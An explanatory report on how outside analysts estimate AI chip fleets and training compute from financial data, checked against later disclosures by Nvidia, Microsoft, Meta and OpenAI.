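# How accurate were finance-based estimates of AI computing power? A comparison with what companies later disclosed

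## What is estimated, and what counts as a check

AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic behind training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, from Nvidia, though Google and Amazon also design their own chips. The number of chips a company controls limits how large a model it can train and how many people it can serve, so investors, governments and researchers want to know the number. Companies seldom publish it, so outside analysts estimate it, mostly from chip makers' earnings, buyers' spending on equipment, and what AI developers paid for rented machines. Analysts also estimate training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a single model. In some cases the company later published its own figure, which we can compare with the estimate.

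Companies have ordinary reasons for disclosing so little. A listed company must report amounts in dollars, but it may group them into broad categories. The hyperscalers (the largest data centre owners, here Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle) publish their capital expenditure, or capex, which is the money they spend on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, points out that they do not say how much of it buys AI chips. Nvidia does not name its big customers in its accounts, and many of its chips go first to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, which makes the company that finally runs them an "indirect customer". OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, and for most of the period they were private firms with no duty to publish accounts. Developers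 are not much more open about individual models. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* looked for the training hardware of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026 and found that it varied widely and was rarely disclosed.

Several groups estimate figures that companies have not disclosed. Omdia, a technology research firm, estimates each customer's chip purchases. It estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, in 2024 (Fortune, 2024). According to Today in the Markets, Omdia combines disclosed capital spending, server shipments and supply-chain intelligence. Bloomberg's analysts estimate what share of Nvidia's revenue comes from each large customer. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, tracks chip prices and rental rates in detail. Epoch AI publishes its models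 with their code, and writers on internet forums have compiled totals from press reports and company filings.

These groups use one another's figures. Epoch AI starts from the Bloomberg and Omdia figures when dividing Nvidia's revenue, and takes many prices from SemiAnalysis. Two estimates may therefore agree only because both rely on the same third one.

### Three calculations

Nearly all the estimates of chip fleets come down to one of three sums. The simplest starts from purchases:

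chips = spending × share going to AI chips ÷ price per chip

Suppose a company reports $10 billion of capex, and an analyst guesses that 30% of it bought AI chips at $30,000 each. The estimate is then $3 billion of chips, or 100,000 chips. If the true share was 40%, the company bought about 133,000. If the price was also lower, at $25,000, it bought 160,000. Errors in the inputs multiply, so two moderate errors in the same direction leave the true count 60% above the estimate in this example. The same calculation can start from Nvidia's revenue instead of capex, using one customer's share of that revenue instead of the share of capex spent on chips.

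The price per chip is harder to establish than it looks. Epoch AI cites a 2023 SemiAnalysis estimate that the GPUs in an eight-GPU H100 server cost about $24,000 each, while the whole server cost about $34,000 per GPU. Dividing spending on servers by the price of bare chips would therefore overcount the chips by some 40%. Nvidia's own figures also leave the price uncertain. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, cited $100 billion in revenue from 4 million Hopper chips outside China, or $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI's reading of the quarterly accounts gives about $126 billion for the same chips, which implies a price closer to $30,000.

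For a developer that rents, the sum uses the cloud bill:

chips = annual cloud bill ÷ (hourly price per chip × 8,760 hours)

A developer that pays $876 million a year at $2 per chip-hour is renting 50,000 chips around the clock. At $3 an hour, the same bill covers only 33,000. Both prices have been realistic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that one-year rentals of an H100 fell from around $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024. Customers with multi-year contracts probably pay less. The bill may also include things other than chip time, which would make the estimated chip count too high.

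A year's bill gives the average size of the fleet over the year, but most people want to know its size on 31 December. If the invented developer doubled its fleet at a steady rate between January and December, the same $876 million would mean about 35,000 chips at the start and 69,000 at the end. To account for this, Epoch AI first estimates the rate of spending at the turn of the year by fitting a growth curve through two annual totals. It then has to guess whether growth came early or late.

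The third sum needs no prices at all:

chips = IT power ÷ watts per installed chip

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment draws, without cooling and other building loads. Each installed chip accounts for much more IT power than its own rating. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but its share of a complete server's power is 1,275 watts, and Epoch AI adds another 14% for the remaining computing equipment, for a total of about 1,453 watts. At that rate, a site with 150 megawatts of IT power holds about 103,000 H100s. An analyst who used the 700-watt rating would get 214,000.

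The number of chips the site can power depends on whether the company's 150 megawatts covers the whole facility or only the computing equipment, which company announcements often leave unclear. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.1 to 1.7 for the ratio of facility power to computing equipment power. If the 150 megawatts is facility power and the ratio is 1.3, the site has enough power for 79,000 H100s.

### Counting GPUs and counting H100 equivalents

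The three sums give a number of chips, but chips differ greatly in speed. To add them up, analysts convert them to H100 equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total rated operations per second. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's rate of 1,979 trillion per second, then multiplies by the number of chips. "Dense" excludes a mode that skips zeros and doubles the advertised speed. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch uses the 16-bit rating.

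Epoch AI's values for four common chips, with the last column worked out from the two before it, are these:

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip | IT watts per installed chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nvidia | 1.00 | 1,453 | 688 |
| GB200 (per GPU) | Nvidia | 2.53 | 2,090 | 1,211 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.66 | 871 | 754 |
| TPUv7 | Google | about 2.3 | about 1,700 | about 1,350 |

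So a company with 100,000 of the GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 systems has 253,000 H100e, and headlines that report these two numbers can seem to contradict each other. The conversion matters most for the power method. The invented 150-megawatt site holds 103,000 H100e if it is full of H100s and about 182,000 if it is full of GB200s, although it contains fewer chips in the second case. An analyst who knows a site's exact power still has to guess the mix of chips, and that mix keeps changing. Nvidia has since followed the GB200's generation, Blackwell, with Vera Rubin, which generated $20 billion in revenue in the quarter reported in November 2026, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

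The H100e is a crude unit because it measures theoretical speed and ignores memory. An H200 counts as exactly one H100e, even though it has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. Estimates in H100e can also be wrong if the word "GPU" is used loosely. A GB200 module carries two Blackwell GPUs, each made of two pieces of silicon, or dies. When Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, he was counting dies, so Epoch AI halves the number to 3 million. Confusing dies with GPUs creates a factor-of-two error, which is larger than most errors a careful analyst makes elsewhere in the calculation.

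### Owned, deployed and used

A company owns the chips it has bought, but has deployed only those that are installed and running. An AI developer uses the chips available to it, whoever owns them. Purchase data help analysts estimate how many chips a company owns, power data how many it has deployed, and cloud bills how many a developer uses.

Epoch AI's median estimates for Google at the end of 2025 show how far apart these quantities can be. Google owned 4.98 million H100e, of which 3.42 million were running. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had the use of 1.58 million of those, and the rest served cloud customers and Google's other products. All three figures are uncertain, especially the last, because Google has never said how much DeepMind gets. Even if these figures were exact, an analyst who estimated the owned fleet perfectly but compared that estimate with a company statement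 about the running fleet would seem to be 46% too high.

OpenAI, by contrast, owned almost no computing power but used an estimated 1.74 million H100e at the same date, so a ranking by ownership would leave it out. The Omdia figure for Microsoft also leaves use unclear. According to Heise's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators*, outsiders could not tell how many of those chips Microsoft used itself and how many were meant for OpenAI.

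The difference between "owned" and "deployed" is the deployment lag, the time from a chip's sale to its first work in a data centre, which runs from weeks to months. Epoch AI's ownership count may also include chips that have not yet reached the company it assigns them to, because Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which can be a server maker. "Used" means available, so a rented chip that sits idle overnight still counts.

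### What makes a fair test

Disclosures come in three grades. A target is a plan for the future, even if it appears in a prospectus. A statement is a company's claim about the present, and a filing is a figure in a document lodged with a securities regulator, where a false number can bring legal trouble. Targets are the weakest evidence, because when an estimate doesn't match one, the company may have missed its target even though the analyst was right. In January 2024 Meta announced how many chips it meant to have by the end of the year, and Epoch AI notes that Meta never confirmed whether it reached that number. Filings can also contain estimates. Nvidia's annual report describes its revenue from indirect customers as "an estimation based upon multiple factors".

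Company statements need interpreting before they can be used to check an estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only leading AI developer to have published its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Rounding alone makes the first figure uncertain by a quarter in either direction. Converting these figures to chips requires deciding whether OpenAI meant IT power (Epoch AI thinks so, with 90% confidence) and which chips drew it. The result is a second estimate, so if it disagrees with the finance-based one, either could be wrong.

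An estimate must also predate the disclosure it is checked against. The analysts revise their public models whenever a company discloses something new, so the current version of a model may already include the figure it appears to predict, in which case comparing the two doesn't test the estimate.

Epoch AI's count of Nvidia's total sales shows how hard it is to separate an estimate from a check on it. Its revenue model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips sold outside China up to October 2025, against Huang's 4 million and 3 million. The usual measure is the error ratio, the estimate divided by the disclosed figure, so 1.2 means the estimate is 20% too high. Here the ratios are 1.08 for Hopper and 0.85 for Blackwell. Epoch AI says it raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's disclosure, so the 1.08 is to some extent the result of fitting the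 model to his figure. The 0.85 is more informative because the Blackwell prices came from analysts' reports and Epoch AI did not adjust the model to close the gap. Still, neither ratio is a fully independent test, because Epoch AI already had Huang's numbers when it published the comparison.

These calculations use only multiplication and division, so a ratio of 0.5 is as bad as a ratio of 2, even though the first is a 50% error and the second a 100% error.

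For estimates that come with a range, another check is whether the disclosed figure fell inside it. To produce its ranges, Epoch AI (2026) draws each uncertain input at random from a plausible spread, repeats the calculation many times, and keeps the middle 90% of the results. If the spreads reflect the real uncertainty, about one disclosure in ten should fall outside the range. This check is easy to pass when the range is wide. The range for DeepMind at the end of 2025 is 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e, so a disclosure inside it would be only weak evidence that the method is accurate. Omdia's published customer figures are single numbers, so they can be checked only by the ratio between estimate and disclosure.

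Comparisons also need to account for Nvidia's financial year, which ends on the last Sunday in January, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Its fiscal 2025 covers roughly February 2024 to January 2025, so treating it as calendar 2024 puts a comparison off by a month. That month matters because Nvidia's data centre revenue rose from $47.5 billion in fiscal 2024 to $115.3 billion in fiscal 2025. At that pace, moving a twelve-month window by one month changes its total by 7 or 8%, about as much as the whole error in the Hopper count.

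## Dividing Nvidia's revenue among its customers, 2023 to 2024: the case of Microsoft

Microsoft has never published how many AI chips it owns, so nobody has been able to check outside estimates against an official count. It is still the natural example of how analysts divide Nvidia's revenue, because it buys most of its AI chips from Nvidia and is Nvidia's largest customer in nearly every estimate. Some of the inputs to these estimates can be checked against Nvidia's filings. The other evidence consists of a Microsoft executive's remark at a conference, a series of power figures from the company, and some internal documents obtained by journalists. All of this evidence sets only loose limits on the number of chips Microsoft owns.

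### Nvidia's anonymous customers

Nvidia has to report any customer that brings in 10% or more of its revenue, but doesn't have to name it. In its filing for the quarter ending in July 2024, it listed four such customers, which accounted for 14%, 11%, 11% and 10% of its $30 billion in revenue. Many news outlets repeated the total of 46%. Quartz, a business news site, followed it with a list of likely top buyers that included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The Motley Fool's *46% of Nvidia's revenue came from 4 mystery customers last quarter* (2024) inferred that Customer A was Microsoft because an analyst had named Microsoft as the biggest buyer of Blackwell chips.

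That is probably a misreading, because the four were direct customers, which Nvidia describes as distributors, system integrators and manufacturers of boards and servers. Nvidia classes cloud companies as indirect customers. It adds that some direct customers may complete their own servers, so a cloud company could in principle appear in the table, but its percentage would leave out whatever it bought through Dell or Supermicro.

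A lot of Nvidia's hardware reaches its end customers through other companies. Epoch AI points out that about 20% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026 came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, presumably in large part the server maker Foxconn. Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data centre revenue from those customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

The letters Nvidia uses for its anonymous customers don't refer to the same companies from one filing to the next. In the annual report for fiscal 2024, the direct customer with 13% of revenue was Customer A. A year later, Quartz reported, Nvidia attributed that fiscal 2024 share to Direct Customer B, and the new Customer A had 12%. Speculation about the customers' identities resumed in August 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported on two anonymous customers with 23% and 16% of a quarter's revenue.

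In its fiscal 2024 report, Nvidia also estimated that one indirect customer, which bought partly through Customer A, accounted for 19% of its revenue that year (Rexaline, 2024, *Does Nvidia Have A Customer Concentration Problem?*). The 13% and the 19% overlap, so they cannot be added together. Nvidia did not name this customer either, but Microsoft is the obvious candidate because it has one of the largest public clouds, supplied OpenAI's computing power, and had few chips of its own design. Epoch AI also cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, in which sources at Nvidia called Microsoft the company's biggest customer in 2024.

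Nvidia's estimate that one customer accounted for 19% of its total revenue in fiscal 2024 is the closest thing to a disclosure of Microsoft's share, if that customer was Microsoft. Total revenue that year was $60.9 billion, according to Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary*, so 19% comes to $11.6 billion, or about 24% of the year's $47.5 billion in data centre revenue. Epoch AI uses 21% for 2024 and extends it back to 2023 with extra uncertainty. The error ratio for 2023 would then be about 0.86, but this depends on the customer's identity and on the accuracy of Nvidia's estimate. The same comparison can't be made for 2024, because in later filings Nvidia reported only that an indirect customer had passed the 10% threshold.

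### From revenue to chips

The method starts with Nvidia's data centre revenue, which was $115.2 billion in fiscal 2025 according to Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025). This includes sales of networking equipment. Computing products made up 86% of data centre revenue in the first half of the year, and the same share of the full year's revenue would be about $99 billion.

Nvidia has disclosed some figures that help divide this revenue among its customers. It said that cloud service providers brought in roughly 45% of data centre revenue in the quarter ending in July 2024, and that "large" ones brought in about 50% in the quarter ending in January 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the large providers are Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and that Nvidia's percentages include chips that reached them through server makers. Nvidia gives the percentages to show how varied its customers are, and counting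 only direct sales would make it look much less dependent on the cloud companies than it is.

Nvidia does not divide the cloud group by company, so the individual shares come from analysts. Bloomberg's analysts estimated in January 2025 that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. Omdia counted chips instead. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, listed most of its estimates of Hopper purchases in 2024, and Epoch AI gives the one for Oracle. For the five hyperscalers, the figures compare as follows:

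| Company | Hopper chips bought in 2024 (Omdia) | Omdia's figures as a share of Nvidia's total revenue | Bloomberg's share of total revenue | Share of data centre revenue used by Epoch AI for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 18% | 19% | 21% |
| Meta | 224,000 | 8.4% | 9.3% | 11% |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 7.4% | 7.5% | 8% |
| Google | 169,000 | 6.3% | 5.6% | 8% |
| Oracle | 125,000 | 4.7% | none given | about 5% |

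Omdia also attributed about 230,000 chips each to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent, and about 200,000 to Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla combined.

The second and third columns agree partly because of how Epoch AI converted Omdia's chip counts into revenue shares. It set the five companies' combined share at 45%, chosen to be consistent with Bloomberg's total while leaving room for Oracle, and used Omdia's counts only to split that 45% among them. The rest of the agreement is in the companies' relative shares. Among the four companies that both firms cover, Microsoft has 45% of the chips in Omdia's figures and 46% of the spending in Bloomberg's.

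The shares in the last column are higher because they are shares of Nvidia's data-centre revenue alone, which excludes businesses such as gaming. Data centres brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that hyperscalers buy nothing from the other businesses. Microsoft's 19% of total revenue is therefore a little over 21% of data-centre revenue (19% divided by 0.88).

Microsoft's 21% share of the $99 billion is $20.8 billion. At $30,000 per chip, that would buy about 690,000 H100s, but the $99 billion also includes sales of other products, such as the first Blackwell systems and the slower chips Nvidia made for China. A better method is to count each type of chip first and then apply Microsoft's share. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hopper chips in 2024, and 21% of those is about 570,000.

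Hyperscalers also get more chips for their money. SemiAnalysis reports that they pay 5 to 10% less for servers than the smaller specialised AI clouds, or neoclouds. It would be wrong to raise Microsoft's count by the full discount, though, because hyperscalers make up about half the market and their lower prices have already pulled down the average. If *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* is their discount, the correction is:

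chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at 50%, a 5% discount gives a correction factor of about 1.03 and a 10% discount gives about 1.06. The correction assumes that the neoclouds' prices are typical of what everyone else pays. It raises the estimate of Microsoft's 2024 purchases from about 570,000 Hoppers to about 590,000.

Adjusting for the chips Nvidia made for China could matter more. Epoch AI assumes that a hyperscaler's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue equals its share of revenue from the flagship chips. But American hyperscalers had no use for the chips made for China, so their share of revenue from the other chips should be higher. Customers billed in China and Hong Kong accounted for 11% of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of fiscal 2025. If a tenth of data centre revenue came from chips that only Chinese customers bought, a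 company with 21% of all data centre revenue would have had 23% of the remainder. Epoch AI's estimate of that company's chip count would then be about 10% too low.

Nvidia's statements about the cloud companies as a group also suggest that the 2024 shares are too low. The shares for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle add up to about 42%, while Nvidia gave 45% for the quarter ending in July 2024 (an error ratio of 0.93) and 50% for the quarter ending in January 2025 (0.84). The July figure may include smaller cloud companies, because Nvidia left out the word "large" that quarter. Neither ratio shows which company's share is too small. For 2025, Epoch AI raised the shares of Amazon, Google and Oracle to fit Nvidia's statements and left Microsoft's at 21%, so those statements cannot be used to test the 2025 shares.

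### Rival totals for Microsoft

Omdia's 485,000 is about 18% below the 590,000 that follows from Epoch AI's inputs. Both numbers are for Hopper chips bought in 2024, so the estimates do disagree. Epoch AI notes that Omdia's total for all of Nvidia's customers was also well below Epoch AI's own total, perhaps because Omdia had counted only part of the year. The press reported Omdia's figures in mid-December, before the year had ended.

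Nvidia declined to comment on Omdia's report, and a Microsoft spokesperson spoke only of expanding partnerships with chip makers (Confino, 2024, *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips*).

Earlier estimates were much less precise. In a 2024 version of its method, Epoch AI started from Nvidia's data centre revenue of $111 billion for the ten quarters to July 2024 and attributed 80 to 85% of it to AI chips. It assumed that every chip sold in 2022 was an A100 (the generation before Hopper) at $10,000 to $15,000, and that every later one was an H100 at $20,000 to $40,000. This gave roughly 3 million H100e. The largest customer share, presumably Microsoft's, was 12 to 25%, or 360,000 to 750,000 H100e. The range is wide mainly because reports of customers' shares conflict, and uncertainty about the price per chip widens it further.

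In late 2024, a writer on an internet forum instead estimated Microsoft's computing power from Meta's. Meta had said it was aiming for 600,000 H100e by the end of the year, and the writer judged from revenue shares that Microsoft would have 25 to 50% more, or 750,000 to 900,000 H100e. Meta's figure was a plan, and any error in it carries over to the estimate. The estimate also depends heavily on the ratio between the two companies. An older set of Bloomberg figures, which the writer had used, gave Microsoft 15% of Nvidia's revenue and Meta 13%, which would put Microsoft at about 690,000 H100e. Bloomberg's later shares of 19% and 9.3% would put it at over 1.2 million.

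The forum figure is a total at the end of 2024, including chips bought in earlier years, while Omdia counted one year's purchases. Press reports put Microsoft's stock at about 150,000 H100s at the end of 2023, and adding those to Omdia's count gives 635,000. But 150,000 looks low given Nvidia's filing. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold over a million GPUs in 2023. If Microsoft was the customer that accounted for 19% of Nvidia's revenue, or 24% of its data centre revenue, it would have received at least 240,000 of them, though not all of those were H100s. Adding 240,000 to Omdia's count instead gives about 725,000, close to the bottom of the forum range.

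### The cross-check from capital spending

Microsoft's capex provides a check on its estimated share of Nvidia's revenue that does not rely on Nvidia's customer figures. The same check works for Meta, because both companies buy most of their AI chips from Nvidia. It works poorly for Google, which spends heavily on its own chips, and for Amazon, whose capex also includes warehouses.

Epoch AI checked its estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's revenue in two ways. It first multiplied each share by Nvidia's revenue and compared the result with the company's capex. With the 2024 shares, the fraction of each company's capex that went to Nvidia grew quickly during 2023 and reached 30% in 2024, as expected when spending shifts towards AI. But keeping Meta's share at 11% would have made that fraction fall in 2025, in the middle of Meta's AI building programme. Epoch AI thought this unlikely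 and raised Meta's share to about 13%.

Epoch AI also sketched a model that estimates a company's spending on Nvidia hardware from its capex. For 2025, this gave Microsoft about 18% of Nvidia's data centre revenue and Meta about 11%. The shares Epoch AI adopted, 21% and about 13%, are both nearly a fifth higher. The two uses of the same capex figures give different results for Meta, and Epoch AI followed the trend. It considers all these numbers compatible, given how rough the capex model is. Using 18% instead of 21% for Microsoft would lower its estimated chip purchases for the year by about one seventh.

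Microsoft has since given more detail about its capex. On its October 2025 earnings call, Microsoft (2025) reported that roughly half of the previous quarter's $34.9 billion went on short-lived assets, primarily GPUs and CPUs (the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers). The trade publication Channel Dive reported that the share for the following quarter was about two thirds of $37.5 billion.

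Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets sets a ceiling on its spending with Nvidia. Epoch AI puts Microsoft's capex for 2025 at about $110 billion. If half to two thirds of that went on short-lived assets, the ceiling was between $55 billion and $73 billion. Epoch AI's figures also imply that Nvidia's data centre revenue was around $200 billion, so a 21% share would be $42 billion, or 38% of Microsoft's capex. That fits under the ceiling, but so would a 27% share, or $54 billion. Microsoft does not disclose how much of its spending on short-lived assets went on CPUs, AMD's GPUs, its own Maia chips or replacements for old servers.

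The spending figures for 2026 are no easier to convert into chip counts. On the July call, Microsoft (2026) put quarterly capex at $41 billion, again with about two thirds on short-lived assets, and said that the total included the effect of higher component prices. An analyst who kept the old prices would therefore count too many chips. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026) reports that capex in the next quarter was $45.2 billion, below Microsoft's forecast of more than $50 billion. Microsoft also published quarterly revenue for Azure, its cloud business, for the first time. Analysts can use the $33.2 billion figure, but it includes storage and ordinary computing as well as AI.

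### Microsoft's partial disclosures

The most specific public statement about chips came in May 2024, when Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, told a Microsoft conference that the company was deploying the equivalent of five Eagle supercomputers every month. Eagle, which Microsoft had entered in a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers six months earlier, had 14,400 H100s. Data Center Dynamics calculated that five Eagles a month is 72,000 H100e a month. Russinovich's slides for another talk, *Inside Microsoft AI hardware innovation*, gave the figure for May 2024 as "30x supercomputers". *Microsoft supercomputers*, Lockwood's collection of the company's public statements, interprets this as five Eagles a month for six months, which would be 432,000 H100e.

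If Microsoft had kept up that pace through 2024, it would have installed 864,000 H100e during the year. Omdia's estimate is 56% of that, and the 590,000 from Epoch AI's inputs is 68%. These percentages don't properly measure the estimates' accuracy, because Russinovich was describing chips going into service, while the analysts were estimating purchases of one chip family. His "equivalent" figure could also include other hardware. His slides listed the A100 and AMD's MI300X as available on Azure, and the Maia 100 for internal use. The figure may also include capacity Microsoft rented from Oracle and smaller clouds, which ran on chips Microsoft never bought.

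Still, the statement is hard to reconcile with the lower purchase estimates. If Microsoft received 240,000 GPUs in 2023 and bought at Omdia's average rate for the first five months of 2024, it would have acquired about 440,000 by the end of May. To deploy 432,000 H100e since November, it would have had to install almost all of them in those six months, yet it was also installing GPUs before November. The lag between purchase and deployment makes the gap harder to explain, and by December 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was saying that the company no longer lacked chips but was short of power. Either the purchase estimates were too low, or much of the 432,000 was hardware they did not cover.

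Leaked documents also suggest a larger fleet. TheFly, a financial news service, relayed a Business Insider report that Microsoft aimed to triple its GPUs during 2024, to 1.8 million by December. That implies Microsoft had about 600,000 at the start of the year and planned to add 1.2 million, twice the number of Hopper purchases implied by Epoch AI's inputs. But the 1.8 million was an internal target, and no later report shows whether Microsoft met it. It also included GPUs of every kind, so many may have been older and much slower than an H100.

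An internal slide deck, also obtained by Business Insider, put Microsoft's data centres at more than 5 gigawatts of IT capacity in early 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics. It also showed that the company had more than doubled its installed GPUs in the second half of 2023, without giving a number, and was running AI clusters in 98 locations. With so many locations, adding up the GPUs at the best-known sites will not give the total. SemiAnalysis estimates that Microsoft's Arizona cluster has about 130,000 GPUs in four buildings, some of which opened only in 2025, and that its first major training cluster, in Iowa, has about 25,000 A100s.

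Microsoft has been only slightly more precise about Fairwater, its newer and much larger design of AI data centre. Lockwood's collection includes a description of "hundreds of thousands" of GB200s, which could mean anything from half a million to over 2 million H100e. In October 2025 Microsoft said the Wisconsin site would grow to 2 gigawatts. If that is IT power and GB200s use all of it, the site would hold about 2.4 million H100e, but the 2 gigawatts is a target with no date for full capacity. Microsoft says the site came online in April 2026, six weeks ahead of schedule.

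Microsoft now reports its company-wide growth in gigawatts. In January 2026 it said it had added nearly one gigawatt in the last quarter of 2025, and it added about another in each of the next two quarters. A gigawatt of IT power used entirely for GB200s would support about 1.2 million H100e, but Microsoft's figure is for total capacity, which includes ordinary cloud servers. The company also said in October 2025 that its AI capacity would rise by over 80% during the fiscal year, but it gave no starting level, so the percentage cannot be converted into a chip count. Outsiders also cannot work out a minimum from OpenAI's disclosed power use, because OpenAI rents from several companies, which Epoch AI notes now include Oracle and CoreWeave as well as Microsoft.

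Microsoft's power capacity allows a rough test of whether the estimated fleet is physically possible. Microsoft says it is on track to double that capacity in two years. At one added gigawatt a quarter, it would have started from about 8 gigawatts in late 2025. The leaked slides support this figure, as they show 5 gigawatts in early 2024 and plans to add 2.5 more, for a total of 7.5.

Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia had sold about 18 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. A 21% share would be about 3.8 million. That much computing power would need 3.1 gigawatts of IT power if it all came from GB200s and 5.5 gigawatts if it all came from H100s. Either amount would fit within 8 gigawatts and leave room for Microsoft's other servers, but a fleet half that size would also fit.

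## Meta's announced GPU totals, 2024 to 2025

Meta has twice announced a year-end target for its total number of GPUs, in January 2024 and January 2025. Nvidia's large customers rarely announce totals for their fleets, so analysts have relied heavily on both numbers.

### The target for 2024

On 18 January 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, posted on Instagram that the company was building infrastructure that would include 350,000 H100s by the end of the year. With other GPUs, the total would be almost 600,000 H100e, according to the text in Tom's Hardware's *Meta will have 350,000 of Nvidia's fastest AI GPUs*. On its next earnings call, Meta (2024) gave the figures as "about" 350,000 and "around" 600,000. In March, Meta (2024) wrote in a post about its new computing clusters that it was "aiming" for these totals.

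The larger number caused confusion from the start. Reuters' *Meta ramps up AI efforts by building chip arsenal, consolidating teams* (2024) reported it as 600,000 GPUs, but Zuckerberg had said H100 equivalents, and an older GPU may be worth less than a third of an H100. It was also unclear which chips he was including. Fortune (2024) noted that Meta might use older Nvidia models for some work and had also designed its own chips, which an estimate based on purchases from Nvidia and AMD would miss.

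Meta has never clearly confirmed that it reached either number. The closest thing to a confirmation came in August 2025, when Meta research scientist Wes Bland put the company's Nvidia GPUs alone at over 600,000 H100e in his conference slides, *AI Infra at Meta* (2025). The original target of 600,000 covered all of Meta's GPUs, so taken literally, Bland's figure would mean Meta had passed it by then. But he linked the figure to the March 2024 post that set out the target, so he may only have been repeating the plan.

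Meta has confirmed part of the total. In a later history of its data centres, Meta (2025) wrote that it built two clusters of about 24,000 H100s each in late 2023, and then a cluster of 129,000 H100s after emptying five data centres of their existing equipment. If these clusters are all separate, they hold about 177,000 H100s, about half of the 350,000. Epoch AI is unsure whether Meta merged the earlier clusters into the later one. Either way, the clusters give only a minimum for Meta's total, because they leave out any H100s it had elsewhere.

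### How 350,000 H100s became 500,000

Zuckerberg's figure of 350,000 H100s was the total Meta would have by the end of 2024, including chips from 2023, but some readers took it as the number Meta would buy during 2024. In March 2024, the trade publication The Next Platform added 350,000 to Omdia's estimate that Meta was due to receive 150,000 H100s in 2023, and arrived at 500,000 by the end of 2024. A reader pointed out the double counting in the comments under the article. ITPro's *Meta unveils two new GPU clusters used to train its Llama 3* also described the 350,000 as chips Meta would acquire to expand its portfolio.

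The misreading inflated the H100 count by 43%, but it made the overall total look right. The Next Platform guessed that Meta also had 76,000 A100s and 62,000 older V100s, together worth about 28,000 H100e. It thought Meta could also afford 24,000 Blackwells, which would add 60,000 H100e at about 2.5 each. With 500,000 H100s, the total is about 590,000 H100e, close to Zuckerberg's "almost 600,000", but the correct figure of 350,000 H100s brings it to less than 440,000 and leaves about 160,000 unexplained.

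Epoch AI appears to have read the announcement in a similar way. It says Meta planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers in 2024, which would be 12.5% of the 2.7 million it estimates Nvidia sold. That is hard to reconcile with a total of 350,000 H100s, because Meta already had nearly 50,000 in its two 2023 clusters. If Omdia's figure of 150,000 for 2023 is right, Meta needed only another 200,000 to reach that total, or about 7% of Nvidia's sales. The mistake probably had little effect on Epoch AI's estimate, since it took Meta's 11% share from analysts' figures and mentioned the plan only for comparison.

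### Omdia's count

Omdia's estimates of 150,000 H100s for 2023 and 224,000 Hoppers for 2024 add up to 374,000, which is 7% above Meta's target of 350,000. If Meta began 2024 with 150,000 and met its target exactly, it bought 200,000 that year, and Omdia's estimate for 2024 is 12% too high. However, some of those Hoppers were presumably H200s, which Meta may have counted among its "other GPUs".

Omdia also estimated that Meta bought 173,000 GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, in 2024, according to *Some stats on AMD vs NVDA AI processors*, a forum copy of an article from The Register. By that estimate, AMD supplied 43% of the GPUs Meta received that year, a far larger share than at Microsoft. The chips were MI300Xs, each rated at about 1.32 H100e, so they come to 228,000 H100e. Adding the 374,000 Hoppers brings the total to 602,000 H100e, an error ratio of 1.00.

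Some of that precision is luck, because two errors in Omdia's figures nearly cancel. Subtracting Zuckerberg's H100 count from his total leaves about 250,000 H100e for other GPUs. Compared with his numbers, Omdia's figures are 24,000 too high for H100s and 22,000 H100e too low for other GPUs.

The sum also leaves out Meta's older chips. Zuckerberg's total did include A100s, according to a Verge article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *Mark Zuckerberg's new goal is creating artificial general intelligence*. If The Next Platform's guess about the number of A100s and V100s is roughly right, adding these chips would raise the sum to 630,000, which is 5% above the target and would still be a good result.

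Possible errors in the inputs are a bigger concern. Omdia's Nvidia count may be too low because it may cover only part of 2024, and its AMD count may be too high. Epoch AI treats the AMD figures as high-end estimates because they attribute about 80% of all MI300X sales to Meta and Microsoft, an unusually large share for two buyers. An 11% share of 2.7 million Hoppers would be about 300,000, a third more than Omdia's 224,000. Adding 150,000 for 2023 gives Meta 450,000 Hoppers, 29% above its H100 target.

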